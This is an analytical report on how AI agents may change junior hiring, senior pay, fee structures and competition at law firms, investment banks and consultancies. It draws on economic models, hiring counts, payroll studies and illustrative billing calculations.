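The same task can be expert work for one rank and easy work for another. Building a discounted cash flow model is probably the hardest thing a first-year analyst does, but a vice president could do it easily. If agents build the models, the analyst's job becomes easier to enter and should pay less, while the vice president is left with harder work and should earn more. Automating this one task would widen the pay gap between them.

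Contract review could have the opposite effect on juniors. If agents find the clauses and an associate still has to judge which ones threaten the deal, the associate's job becomes more demanding, and law firms would hire fewer associates and pay them more. In a later essay about AI in general, *Beyond Job Displacement* (2026), Autor and Thompson argue that the number of automated tasks matters less than most debates about job losses assume, because it also matters which tasks are automated.

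If agents took over the expert part of the work in these professions, pay would probably fall without the rise in employment seen among inventory clerks. Lawyers would still need a licence, however easy the remaining work became. Banks and consultancies choose recruits partly as future partners, so they would have little reason to open junior jobs to anyone who could do the tasks.

### Predictions and tests

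The models are weakest on prices. Ide and Talamàs fix the value of each unit of output, and Autor and Thompson assume that competition pushes prices down to cost. Neither assumption fits a leading law firm or a bank that charges a success fee. In the model by Zhang and colleagues, a leading law firm may raise its markup as price-sensitive work moves to cheaper rivals.

The models are hard to test because a slump in deals would also reduce junior hiring. Comparisons within firms, such as juniors' pay against seniors', are more informative than a fall in hiring alone. The table applies each model to banks, consultancies and law firms, and some entries go beyond what the economists who built the models claimed.

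| Model | Junior jobs | Senior pay | Firm size | Prices | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task model | Fewer, unless new tasks or extra demand make up for it | Depends on how much of seniors' own work agents take | Shrinks if clients respond weakly to lower fees | Fall with costs | Juniors keep their share of fee income although agents do much of their old work and no new tasks have appeared |
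| Complementary tasks | Safe while people still do an essential task, then a sudden fall | Rises while judgement limits quality | Depends on demand | Lower for work of the same quality | Jobs disappear steadily, task by task, and the work that people still do gets no better |
| Hierarchy, junior-level agents working alone | Fewer and worse paid | Rises | Fewer people per partner | Fixed by assumption | Juniors' pay rises relative to seniors' |
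| Hierarchy, senior-level agents working alone | More | Falls for most, rises for the best | More people per remaining senior | Fixed by assumption | Firms add senior posts as agents reach senior level |
| Hierarchy, agents that only advise | Better paid | Lower than with agents that work alone | Juniors need fewer seniors | Fixed by assumption | The pay gap between ranks widens |
| Expertise | Fewer and better paid if agents take the easy part, more and worse paid if they take the expert part | Rises if agents take seniors' easier tasks | Depends on how many people qualify | Fall to cost | Pay and employment in one rank move in the same direction while demand is steady |

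## Hiring and employment data

Economic models give conflicting predictions about how agents will affect junior jobs. Hiring data so far show weak graduate hiring in law, mixed results in consulting and no clear trend in investment banking. Across the US economy, employment of young people in occupations exposed to AI has fallen well behind employment in other work. But much of the weakness began before agents could do junior employees' tasks, and several other factors could explain it.

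### New graduates in law

Law has the best hiring counts of the three fields. SurePoint's *Law School Hiring Report* (2026) covers the Am Law 200, the 200 US firms with the highest revenue. Laterals are associates hired from other firms.

| Year | New graduates hired | Laterals hired |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,247 | 10,400 |
| 2022 | 7,489 | 8,941 |
| 2023 | 7,640 | 6,476 |
| 2024 | 7,417 | 7,000 |
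| 2025 | 7,426 | 7,852 |

Law firms hired an unusually large class of graduates in 2021 to make up for the pandemic. Graduate hiring then barely changed for four years, while the firms' combined revenue grew by tens of billions of dollars, according to Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026). In 2025 the firms hired 6 per cent more associates than in 2024, and nearly all of the increase came from lateral hires.

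Other counts look worse. According to *Employment for the Class of 2025* (Gray and Taylor, 2026), a report by NALP, an association of legal careers professionals, firms with more than 500 lawyers hired about 540 fewer graduates than the year before. That is a drop of 7.5 per cent, to 6,588, and the first since 2014. But the graduating class also shrank by 7 per cent. About 18 per cent of all graduates went to these firms in both years, so a student's chance of getting such a job hardly changed. (SurePoint, citing a different source, has the number of graduates rising by 8 per cent, in which case the odds got worse.)

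Total associate hiring fell by about 5 per cent in 2025, and the share of hires straight from law school fell from 46 to 38 per cent, according to Firm Prospects, a data company that tracks 4,000 firms (ABA Journal, *Firms are pivoting toward associates with more experience, new report says*). These figures imply that firms hired about a fifth fewer graduates. That is hard to reconcile with NALP's data, which show a fall of about 3 per cent in graduate hiring at firms with 500 lawyers or fewer. Firm Prospects may miss more of the graduates than NALP does.

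These counts are weak evidence about the effects of agents, because law firms recruit so early. Large firms chose most of the graduates who joined them in autumn 2025 in 2023, and employed them as summer associates in 2024. Above the Law, a legal news site, notes that large firms were already recruiting fewer summer associates in 2023 and 2024. Firms now recruit even earlier, and made 85 per cent of their offers in the 2025 cycle before July. In spring 2026 they were mostly choosing students who would start work in autumn 2028. A firm that decided then to replace some graduates with agents could cut hiring sooner only by turning down its own summer associates or withdrawing offers.

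Law firms' next few entry-level classes will probably be smaller. In 2025 the largest firms had their smallest summer classes since 2012, and the median number of summer offers was the lowest on record, according to LSAC, which runs the US law school admission test. Meanwhile, firms want experienced lawyers. The Am Law 200 advertised 636 new jobs in the first quarter of 2026, 21.6 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Leopard Solutions' *Q1 2026 Legal Jobs Report* (2026). SurePoint's *Legal Hiring Remained Resilient Throughout Q2* found that open positions in finance, mergers and private equity were still rising in the second quarter.

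Graduate hiring is flat while demand for experienced associates is growing, as one would expect if agents were taking over beginners' work. But firms also hired more experienced lawyers from other firms than graduates in 2021 and 2022, before they used language models much. Artificial Lawyer suggests older reasons, such as clients who object to paying for beginners, and experienced associates' higher rates and lower training costs. A few firms do name AI as a cause, including MinterEllison in Australia (LawFuel, *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs*, 2026) and Clifford Chance (Axios, *AI threatens Big Law's talent pipeline*).

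### Analysts in investment banks

Banking seems to have no public count of analysts like SurePoint's count of law firm associates, so the evidence consists of remarks and aggregate figures. In June 2026 Debasish Patnaik, who leads McKinsey's AI arm, said banks were cutting junior analyst classes by as much as two thirds, according to StrategyU's *The strategy consulting industry in 2026*. That figure is the largest cut, not the typical one, and the banks are unnamed.

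Journalists who cover bank recruitment disagree with him. Davies wrote in November that graduate hiring had not fallen across the industry. In April, Tran (2026) reported in the Australian Financial Review article *Investment Banking Graduate Numbers Climb as AI Usage Surges* that graduate numbers were rising and that banks now expected more from each analyst. Neither article is conclusive about New York or London, but a two-thirds cut across the industry would be hard for these journalists to miss. Most likely, some banks have cut deeply and most have not.

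Total headcounts are too broad to show whether banks are hiring fewer analysts. *Is AI really killing finance and banking jobs?* (Burleigh, 2025), a Fortune article, compared headcounts in the third quarter of 2025 with a year earlier. JPMorgan had gained 2,000 employees, Goldman Sachs had gained about 1,800 to reach 48,300, and Bank of America had lost four. These totals include branch staff, engineers and compliance officers. If Goldman hired 500 analysts a year (an invented figure) and halved that number, its headcount would fall by about 0.5 per cent, and growth elsewhere in the bank would hide the cut.

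Burleigh's interviews suggest restraint in hiring. An Accenture executive who works with banks said that many of them wanted enough productivity to avoid hiring for 24 months, though they expected to need more people eventually. Hiring of MBA graduates has also weakened somewhat. The share of Harvard MBA students without a job offer three months after graduating rose from 4 per cent in 2021 to 15 per cent in 2024. That rise came before capable agents, and 2021 was an exceptionally good year for job seekers.

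### Consulting headcounts and graduate intake

StrategyU, which trains consultants, has collected headcounts for the large firms. Accenture and the accounting firms also sell audit, tax advice or outsourcing, so only part of their work resembles McKinsey's.

| Firm | Earlier headcount | Latest headcount | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | 45,100 (end of 2023) | About 40,000 (May 2025) | −11% |
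| PwC | 364,000 (June 2025) | 369,945 (June 2026) | +2% |
| EY | 406,209 (a year before) | 415,182 | +2% |
| Accenture | 779,000 (August 2025) | 814,000 (August 2026) | +4% |

BCG had 33,500 employees at the end of 2025, and its revenue grew by 7 per cent that year. Bain had 17,519, after a 5 per cent drop in 2024.

McKinsey's loss of 5,000 people is the largest in its history, but the timing doesn't suggest that agents caused it. Its chief executive, Bob Sternfels, said in January 2026 that the firm had 40,000 people and 20,000 agents, up from 3,000 agents about a year and a half earlier. McKinsey therefore lost most of the 5,000 while it had few agents, and its headcount held steady as the number of agents grew. StrategyU says consultancies hired too many people after 2020 and have been correcting since.

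Graduate intake is a better measure of junior jobs, but firms rarely publish it. PwC cut its UK graduate intake from 1,500 to 1,300 in 2025. Its UK head blamed a slowdown in investment, hiring and deal-making, and said that new tools and training were offsetting more serious disruption "for now". Starting salaries at the big strategy firms have stayed roughly the same for three years, which is consistent with weak demand for juniors, whatever the cause.

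EY may also be moving some jobs to cheaper countries. Its workforce in the Americas shrank by 4.9 per cent while its global entities, which include shared teams that work for EY offices around the world, grew by 12.3 per cent. American hiring data don't distinguish between jobs lost to workers abroad and jobs lost to agents.

### Payroll records of young Americans

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the most cited study of AI and junior jobs. It uses records from the payroll company ADP for a fixed set of US employers that together have 3.5 to 5 million workers. The data in the August 2026 version run to June 2026. The study ranks occupations by how much a model like GPT-4 could speed up their tasks and divides them into five groups.

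Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 per cent in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 per cent in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

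The gap comes from hiring. Departures of young workers fell at least as much in exposed jobs as in others, so employers were not dismissing more people from exposed jobs. Base pay has followed much the same trend in both groups, but the records leave out bonuses, which make up much of a banker's income.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the fifth least exposed, allowing for other differences between them.

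| Allowing for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Allowing for education shrinks the gap most, and the last two gaps could be due to chance. If graduates are doing badly for reasons other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, the smaller gap is the better estimate. But if they are doing badly because AI is good at what universities teach, allowing for education removes part of the effect the study is meant to measure.

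The interest-rate result is less reliable for deal work than it appears, because the measure is based on how jobs responded to rate changes before 2020 and mostly captures industries such as construction. Takeovers often depend on borrowed money, so a rise in rates could easily cut demand for junior bankers and merger lawyers without showing up in this test.

Exposed occupations were also on a different path before ChatGPT. They grew faster than other occupations early in the pandemic and led them by 13 points by mid-2020. They have since lost about 30 points relative to other occupations, of which roughly 13 reversed the pandemic gain and 17 took them below where they started. If the decline had only reversed that gain, it would have ended in late 2022.

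The most relevant result for banks, consultancies and law firms covers professional, information and financial services together. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in this sector was 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, with a margin of error from 7 to 35. Across all industries, the gap was 13.2 points in ADP but only 2.2 in the survey. The finding therefore holds up best in office work, though this sector includes software companies, where young programmers have struggled.

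The study is much weaker evidence about law than about analysts at banks and consultancies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list lawyers among the jobs that people can do remotely but that have relatively low exposure to AI. That exposure rating is based on GPT-4, and one based on today's agents would probably be higher. Most American law students also graduate at 25 or later, so few associates fall into the youngest age group. Among 26- to 30-year-olds, the gap was 4.8 points and could be due to chance.

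### Employers that adopted AI

High exposure doesn't mean an employer uses AI. Two research teams have compared employers that adopted AI with those that did not, and reached opposite conclusions.

Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger studied American résumés and job adverts in a 2025 paper. According to a review, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026), they found that junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because those firms hired fewer juniors. The review also describes the objection that this fall need not mean firms are targeting juniors, because a general hiring slowdown hurts young people most, as they are the ones looking for a first job.

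Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations, including legal professionals and financial advisers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, workers who used chatbots had the same earnings and hours as similar workers who didn't, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2 per cent. None of the 11 occupations showed a significant effect.

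Research on Denmark also found fewer young people working in exposed occupations, as in the United States. But workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not changed their hiring of young workers more than other workplaces had. If AI were taking over juniors' tasks, hiring of young workers should have fallen more where people used AI most.

The two studies measure AI adoption differently. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger infer it from job adverts that mention AI skills, which Humlum and Vestergaard consider an uncertain guide to actual use. A firm that advertises for AI specialists may be reorganising more thoroughly than one that hands out chatbot licences, and may also have had other reasons to change its mix of staff. The Danish survey is better evidence about use because it asks people directly. However, its records end in December 2024, when agents could do very little professional work.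 It shows that chatbots had not displaced Danish juniors by then, but it does not cover the effects of agents since.

### Newer studies from 2026

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, examined whether the recent pattern is unusual. Using government records from 21 states, they compared the change in employment of 22- to 24-year-olds in exposed industries with the change in other industries, then subtracted the same comparison for people aged 35 to 44. On this measure, young workers' relative employment in exposed industries fell by about 16 per cent between 2022 and the end of 2025.

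The same calculation for the downturns of 2001 and 2008–09, using the same list of exposed industries, gives losses of about 15 and 18 per cent. Generative AI did not exist then, so an economic shock alone can produce a gap of this size. However, exposed industries also shed older workers in the earlier downturns, while this time their employment of older workers held steady or rose slightly. That is consistent with AI replacing juniors, but also with firms keeping their staff and no longer recruiting.

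In a second source, the government's monthly household survey, the estimated loss was about 12 per cent up to September 2026. When Meng and Chen gave every occupation and state equal weight, the estimate fell to about 2 per cent, which could have been due to chance. Because the result depends so much on the weighting, it can't support precise claims about AI.

*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) uses the same survey to examine unemployment in June, July and August 2026. Recent graduates' unemployment rate did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees. Counting those who wanted a job but weren't searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

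This result is evidence against a sudden collapse of entry-level work. It is compatible with the payroll study because a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a shop counts as employed, and the ADP data show growth in less exposed jobs.

### Separating AI from the other causes

At least five other stories could explain weak junior hiring.

- Interest rates rose sharply from March 2022, which made deals harder to finance.
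- Firms hired too many people in 2021 and 2022, and then needed fewer.
- Deal activity was weak, so banks and law firms had less work.
- Firms moved junior work to cheaper countries.
- Firms hired less because they expected AI to do the work later.

AI can reduce hiring before any agent has replaced a worker, because firms may cut recruitment in the hope of future productivity gains. In hiring data, a bank that skips a hiring round for this reason looks the same as one whose agents already build its merger models, until work piles up at the first bank and it has to recruit again.

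Different comparisons remove different causes.

| Comparison | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| One profession's hiring over time | Nothing | All five causes |
| Exposed and other occupations | A slowdown that hits all young workers equally | Trouble specific to office work, such as fewer deals |
| Exposed and other jobs in the same firm | A bad year across the whole firm | Over-hiring of analysts in particular, or moving their work abroad |
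| Firms that did and didn't adopt AI | Shocks that hit both groups alike, such as interest rates | Cuts in expectation of AI, and work that moved to rivals |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared jobs within firms. Young workers in AI-exposed jobs still did worse, but the size and precision of the estimates varied with the sample, and changes in how they processed the data affected these results more than their other results. They couldn't compare firms that had adopted AI with firms that hadn't, because ADP hides the firms' names.

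Some of the rival explanations are getting weaker with time. The gap in the ADP data kept widening after interest rates stabilised and began to fall. The effect of over-hiring in 2021 should also fade. Am Law 200 firms took on about 1,750 more graduates that year than in 2022, but SurePoint finds that only about half of new associates stay three years, so most of that surplus has gone. Weak deal activity is a poor explanation for 2025 and 2026, when Moelis reported rising revenue and law firms advertised for more merger lawyers.

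Outsourcing and cuts made in expectation of AI are harder to rule out as explanations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a gap even among jobs that people can't do remotely, which suggests that sending work abroad doesn't fully explain the gap across the economy. But work on bankers' spreadsheets and consultants' slides is easy to send abroad, and EY's figures suggest that some of it is going there.

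### Fewer hires, the same headcount and more output

Headlines about falling graduate recruitment and company reports of steady headcount can both be right, because a firm's headcount depends on how many people leave as well as how many join.

Suppose a consultancy employs 1,000 people. In a normal year 150 leave, and it replaces them with 100 graduates and 50 experienced hires. Then the job market slows and only 120 leave, so the firm hires 60 graduates and 60 experienced people. It still employs 1,000 people but has cut graduate hiring by 40 per cent without dismissing anyone. If each employee now produces 5 per cent more, the firm's output rises by 5 per cent.

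Agents could account for that extra 5 per cent, but so could longer hours or a more experienced workforce. In Humlum and Vestergaard's survey, 85 per cent of chatbot users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. When people do that, AI raises output without reducing hours or headcount, and the firm may then be able to hire fewer people the following year.

Headcount also reacts slowly to cuts in hiring. If a firm of 1,000 people cut its graduate intake from 100 to 80 and everything else stayed normal, it would shrink by 20 people, or 2 per cent, in the first year. Lateral hiring makes hiring figures harder to interpret, because an associate who changes firms counts as a new hire even though the profession gains nobody. More than half of the roughly 15,300 associates the Am Law 200 hired in 2025 came from other firms.

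### What replacement would look like

Evidence that agents were replacing juniors would have several features at once:

- Junior hiring would fall after a firm began using agents for regular work, and by more than at similar firms that had not.
- It would fall most in teams whose work agents do well, such as contract review, and least in those that mainly negotiate or meet clients.
- Junior hours per deal would fall while the number and size of deals held steady.
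- The firm would not have moved the work to a cheaper office or given it to experienced hires.
- Hiring would stay low when deals were plentiful and the surplus from 2021 had gone.

The studies so far cover parts of the first and last of these. The third would be the most convincing, and law firms can already check it because associates log their hours by client and task. If junior lawyers spent 400 hours reviewing a data room in 2024 and spend 150 in 2026 for a company of the same size, the firm can see the change two years before it appears in recruitment figures.

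## Fees, revenue and who gets the work

When agents cut the hours a job needs, the firm may earn less from the job, keep the savings as profit, or lose the job to a cheaper rival. The outcome depends on how the firm charges and what else the client could buy. Law has the best public data on this. The large consultancies have disclosed a little about their contracts, while banks' financial statements mostly give total fees.

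### The same saving under different fees

In the hypothetical law firm, one partner has four associates, who each bill 1,800 hours a year at $600 an hour and each cost $400,000 a year. If agents let them do the same work in 30 per cent fewer hours, each would need 1,260 hours. The table shows what the partner keeps after paying the associates.

| Type of fee | Revenue | Surplus with four associates | Surplus with 30% fewer associates |
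|---|---|---|---|
| Any type, before agents | $4.32m | $2.72m | – |
| Hourly | $3.02m | $1.42m | $1.90m |
| Fixed | $4.32m | $2.72m | $3.20m |
| Fixed, after clients negotiate 15% off | $3.67m | $2.07m | $2.55m |
| Outcome-based, target met | $5.20m | $3.60m | $4.08m |
| Outcome-based, target missed | $3.00m | $1.40m | $1.88m |

Under hourly billing, clients keep the whole $1.3 million saving and the partner's surplus falls by almost half. Cutting staff doesn't make up the loss, because each lost hour costs the firm $600 in revenue and saves only $222 in pay. The firm would have to raise its hourly rate by 43 per cent, to $857, or sell the 2,160 spare hours. Rates at the largest American firms rose by about 9 per cent in 2025, and at that pace the increase would take about four years.

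Under a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving until the client asks for a discount. In the outcome-based rows, the assumed fee is $3 million, plus $2.2 million if the client reaches an agreed target. If the chance of reaching it is 60 per cent, average revenue is again $4.32 million. Agents lower the cost of the work without necessarily making the target easier to reach, so the firm gains from the spare hours but still carries the risk of missing the target.

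Some legal tasks already take far more than 30 per cent less time. *Move over, “Death of the billable hour”* (Engelland, 2026) quotes a manager at the law firm DLA Piper who said that due diligence on some financial contracts now takes two hours instead of 15 to 20. At $600 an hour, the bill would drop from at least $9,000 to $1,200.

A partner at Saul Ewing, another American firm, told the same conference that his clients were barely pushing for alternatives to hourly billing. They have little reason to, because a client who pays by the hour gets the saving automatically, provided the firm uses agents and records its hours honestly. The firm has more reason than its clients to move away from hourly billing, but less bargaining power.

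### How a cheaper rival can raise a top firm's price

Clients can also move work to another firm. Zhang, Esposito and Yang used a model and a large set of public data to analyse this in their November 2026 study of American legal services. All three work for micro1, which makes three of the legal AI benchmarks they cite, and Yang led their development. The findings on courts, jobs and revenue don't depend on the benchmarks.

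In the model, a client company chooses between a premium law firm and a cheaper challenger for each outside matter, and decides whether to let its lawyers use AI. The benefit of AI is the same on every matter, but the loss the client fears grows with the amount at stake. If AI saves $50,000 and the client fears losing 0.1 per cent of the value at stake, it allows AI on matters worth up to $50 million and forbids it above that.

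When agents improve the challenger's service, the premium firm mostly loses work on which clients allow AI. Zhang and colleagues also assume that clients are more price-sensitive about this work than about work on which they restrict AI. The premium firm's remaining clients therefore care less about price on average, and its most profitable price rises.

If the premium firm doesn't use AI itself, its best markup over cost is:

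p − m = (B + F) / (λ_B × B + λ_F × F)

Here p is the hourly price, m is the hourly cost, and B and F are the restricted and flexible hours that clients buy. The two λ values measure how quickly demand for each kind of hour falls as the price rises.

Suppose an hour costs the firm $400, and each extra $100 on the price loses it about a tenth of the restricted hours and a quarter of the flexible ones. The challenger then improves its service by an amount worth $200 an hour to clients with flexible work. Solving the model with these invented figures gives:

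| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Premium firm's price | $900 | $1,026 |
| Restricted hours | 500 | 441 |
| Flexible hours | 500 | 188 |
| Surplus over cost | $500,000 | $394,000 |

The firm raises its price by 14 per cent but sells 37 per cent fewer hours and earns a fifth less surplus. If it had kept its price at $900, it would have sold 774 hours and made $387,000, only slightly less than it makes at the higher price. A firm that valued its client relationships might well leave its price alone, so the prediction of a price rise is weaker in practice than it looks on paper.

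The price rise also depends on several conditions:

- Flexible work must be more price-sensitive than restricted work. Zhang and colleagues assume this separately, and it doesn't follow from clients' rules on AI.
- The premium firm must have some of each kind of work.
- Its own use of AI must stay the same. If it adopts agents too, its costs fall and its service improves, and these changes push its price in opposite directions.
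- The challenger's fee and the total amount of outside work must not change.

Economists have described something similar in medicine, where the maker of a branded drug may raise its price after cheap generics arrive, because the remaining patients are loyal to the brand.

A firm's average hourly rate can rise even if none of its prices do. If a firm charges $1,200 an hour for 500 restricted hours and $800 for 500 flexible ones, its average rate is $1,000. If it loses 200 of the flexible hours, the average rises to $1,050.

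### Revenue and hours at American law firms

The figures for 2025 look roughly as the model predicts. Revenue at the 100 highest-earning firms grew by 13.0 per cent, while billable hours at 50 of them grew by 0.1 per cent. The rates that clients agreed to pay rose by about 9.3 per cent at these firms, compared with 7.3 per cent across a broader sample. Hours grew faster at midsize firms, by roughly 5 per cent in the second half of the year. Standard rates exceed $1,000 an hour at the top firms and are around $600 elsewhere, so clients can save a lot by moving routine work to cheaper firms.

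Higher rates and flat hours together explain about 9 of the 13 percentage points of revenue growth. The rest may come from differences between the samples, since the revenue figures cover all 100 firms and include fixed fees and offices abroad, which the hours data exclude.

A busy deal market could produce much the same numbers. In 2025, the top 100 law firms' revenue, adjusted for inflation, was 11 per cent above its 2010–2019 trend, but it had been 10 per cent above that trend in the deal boom of 2021, before law firms had these tools. Corporate clients had also been sending routine work to cheaper firms for years.

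Zhang and colleagues looked for AI's effect by comparing areas of law. If AI were moving work away from large firms, the areas that models handle best should have lost the most hours since 2022. Models do best in patent and tax work, and hours there did fall, but mostly before 2022. The link between model performance and the change in hours since then is weak, and the comparison covers only eight areas.

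Cheaper firms may also have more to gain from AI. Zhang and colleagues matched 41 firms to a ranking of AI integration based on surveys of associates. Firms in the top group earned an average of $1.30 million per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the lowest group. This fits the idea that firms competing on price adopt AI sooner, though associates' opinions of their firm's software are a rough measure of how much work it does.

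None of these data identify the clients that allow AI. They also can't separate higher prices for the same work from a shift toward more expensive work, or show how much AI contributed to either. Law firms could answer part of this from their billing records by comparing what they charged for the same task at the same seniority before and after routine work left the firm.

### Work that clients do themselves

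In the model, a company also brings a category of legal work in-house if it has enough of that work for the savings to cover the fixed cost of lawyers, tools and supervision. The break-even number of jobs a year is F / (p − c), where F is that fixed cost, p the outside price per job and c the inside cost per job.

Suppose a company pays an outside firm $3,000 for each contract review. A small in-house team would cost $400,000 a year plus $1,000 per review, so the company would need 200 reviews a year to break even. If agents reduced those costs to $300,000 and $500, it would need only 120. But if agents also let the outside firm charge $1,500, the company would need 300, and it would have less reason to hire its own lawyers than before agents existed.

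Here Zhang and colleagues differ from Luis Garicano, whose theory of hierarchies underlies several models of AI and expert work. In a 2026 paper that they cite, he argues that AI may erode specialists' cost advantage and move work into client companies. So far the employment data don't show this shift. Among American lawyers employed in the private sector, the share working in-house rose from 22.8 per cent in 2010 to 28.7 per cent in 2019 and 29.0 per cent in 2024, with most of the increase between 2013 and 2016. Industries that used more AI didn't hire more in-house lawyers either, although that measure covers AI use across the whole business, not only in its legal department.

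These figures end in 2024, when agents could do little legal work. They also count people rather than tasks, so a legal department that reviews twice as many contracts with the same ten lawyers looks unchanged. For 2026, Engelland reports one conference attendee's impression that clients are already using AI to bring work in-house.

Individuals have clearly started doing more of their own legal work. In federal civil cases other than prisoners' petitions, the share with a self-represented party rose from 11.6 per cent in fiscal 2022 to 16.8 per cent in fiscal 2025, after nearly two decades between 9.5 and 12.1 per cent. Measured against prisoners' petitions in the same districts, the rise was 6.6 points. Household spending on lawyers didn't fall, so many of these people may otherwise have brought no case. The change was much smaller in the kinds of case that corporate firms handle. The share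 of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose by 2.5 points in contract disputes and half a point in intellectual property.

### Outcome-based fees in consulting

Michael Birshan, who runs McKinsey in the UK, Ireland and Israel, told reporters on 4 November 2025 that the firm was agreeing more performance-based arrangements, according to Financial News' *AI will overhaul consulting fees, McKinsey says*. Business Insider's *AI is reshaping how McKinsey makes money* reports that about a quarter of the firm's global fees now come from outcome-based pricing. City AM's *AI is driving McKinsey’s business model and talent overhaul* puts the share at roughly a third, citing an unnamed source.

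Such contracts usually include a fixed amount to cover costs, according to Miami Herald's *AI is forcing McKinsey, BCG, Bain to rethink consulting fees*. They suit long projects in which the consultants help carry out the change, but work poorly for market-entry studies, where the client may not know for years whether the advice was right. According to Hunt Scanlon, pure strategy work is now less than a fifth of McKinsey's business, which helps explain how the firm could get to a quarter.

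McKinsey has not said how large the fixed part is, how often it misses a target or who measures the result. It is also unclear whether the one-quarter figure counts whole contracts or only the part of each fee that depends on results. If it counts whole contracts and half of each fee is fixed, only about an eighth of McKinsey's fees depend on results. If the client would almost certainly reach the target anyway, the arrangement is little more than a fixed fee paid late.

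BCG's chief executive, Christoph Schweizer, told The Wall Street Journal in 2026 that three quarters of the firm's largest AI projects had variable fees, compared with "significantly less than a third" of its other work. He added that his first project as a partner had a variable fee, so such fees predate AI. He attributed the change to the novelty of the projects, not to the hours that agents save.

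Most of the industry has moved much less towards outcome-based fees. *方法论没有死，价格死了* (李, 2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, cites figures from TSIA, an industry research group, showing that these fees average 3 per cent of professional-services revenue and that more than half of the firms TSIA covers have none. It also cites a mid-2026 HFS Research finding that 76 per cent of corporate buyers were open to paying by results or sharing gains, but only 5 per cent had signed such a contract. Chinese buyers still compare consultancies by their price per day.

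The main obstacle to charging for results is measuring them, and faster analysis by AI agents doesn't remove it. Suppose a consultancy promises to cut a manufacturer's purchasing costs by 10 per cent, and the price of steel then falls by 8 per cent. The two sides can't settle the fee unless they agreed beforehand on a starting figure and on how to allow for steel prices. According to TSIA's survey, fewer than 10 per cent of firms record a client's starting position before the project begins.

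Clients can get a share of the savings more simply, by asking for a discount. Companies are demanding savings from Accenture and the Big Four accounting firms, according to The Irish Times' *Consultants head for a showdown with their own clients* (2026). Total spending on strategy consulting still grew by 2.3 per cent in 2025 and is forecast to grow by 4 per cent in 2026, according to an essay by Rod Moshtagi and Sayash Kapoor summarised in Neely's *Consulting firms were never really selling slides* (2026).

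These totals are a poor guide to the price of analysis, because the firms are replacing old work with new. The Big Four's UK revenue grew by about 2 per cent in their last financial year, while general consulting shrank and regulatory and AI work grew (Ward-Brennan, 2026, *Why consulting giants aren't quaking at Anthropic's new AI venture*). The Miami Herald reports that BCG expected AI work to reach about 40 per cent of its revenue by 2026, and that AI and technology already account for about 30 per cent of Bain's. A consultancy could lose money on market studies and still report growth if its clients need help installing the technology that made the studies cheap.

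### Success fees in banking

Faster modelling lowers a bank's success fee only if clients demand a lower one or a rival undercuts it. Moelis's average fee rose in 2025, which does not suggest such pressure, but averages can mislead here as they do in law. A few larger deals would raise the average even if every client had negotiated a discount.

Clients with their own deal teams could do more of the analysis themselves. For example, a team that costs $3 million a year and saves $1 million in fees on each medium-sized acquisition, after its other costs, would break even at three deals a year. Few companies buy that many businesses, but many private equity funds do, so the funds would probably be the first to move work in-house.

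Those clients would still want some of what a bank sells. An agent can value a company but can't call the chief executive of a rival that might pay more for it. A success fee also protects the client, which pays little if the deal collapses but would have to pay its own team either way. Clients may therefore hire banks for narrower jobs before they stop hiring them. A client that arrives with a finished valuation has a good argument for a lower fee.

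### Law firms built around AI

Several lawyers have started firms that use AI in place of junior staff. Law360 Pulse's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates* describes Michael Pierson and Joel Ferdinand's firm. Chris Kercher left Quinn Emanuel, a large litigation firm, after 17 years to start a practice without the usual large base of junior lawyers, according to LawFuel's *Quinn Emanuel’s “AI evangelist” quits to build the anti-pyramid law firm* (2026). LawFuel's *Ex-Latham Lawyer Launches ‘NewMod’ AI-Driven Law Firm Targeting Private Equity Clients* (2026) covers the firm closest to deal work, Nic Vetta's, which serves companies owned by private equity funds.

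A new firm that uses AI agents can charge fees that an established firm would find hard to match. Suppose a due-diligence review takes the established firm 200 associate hours at $600 an hour. It bills $120,000 and keeps about $76,000 after paying the associates. At the new firm, a partner working with agents does the review in 30 hours for a fixed $60,000, or $2,000 per partner hour. If the established firm matches that fee without using agents, it keeps about $16,000. If it uses agents, it has to find other work for its associates or let some go.

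Large clients may still hesitate to leave premium firms. Zhang and colleagues list what these firms offer besides labour, including reputation, relationships and knowledge gained across many deals, and these matter most when a client can't easily judge the quality of the work. Partners who leave take some of these advantages with them, so they may be a bigger threat to their old employers than software companies are.

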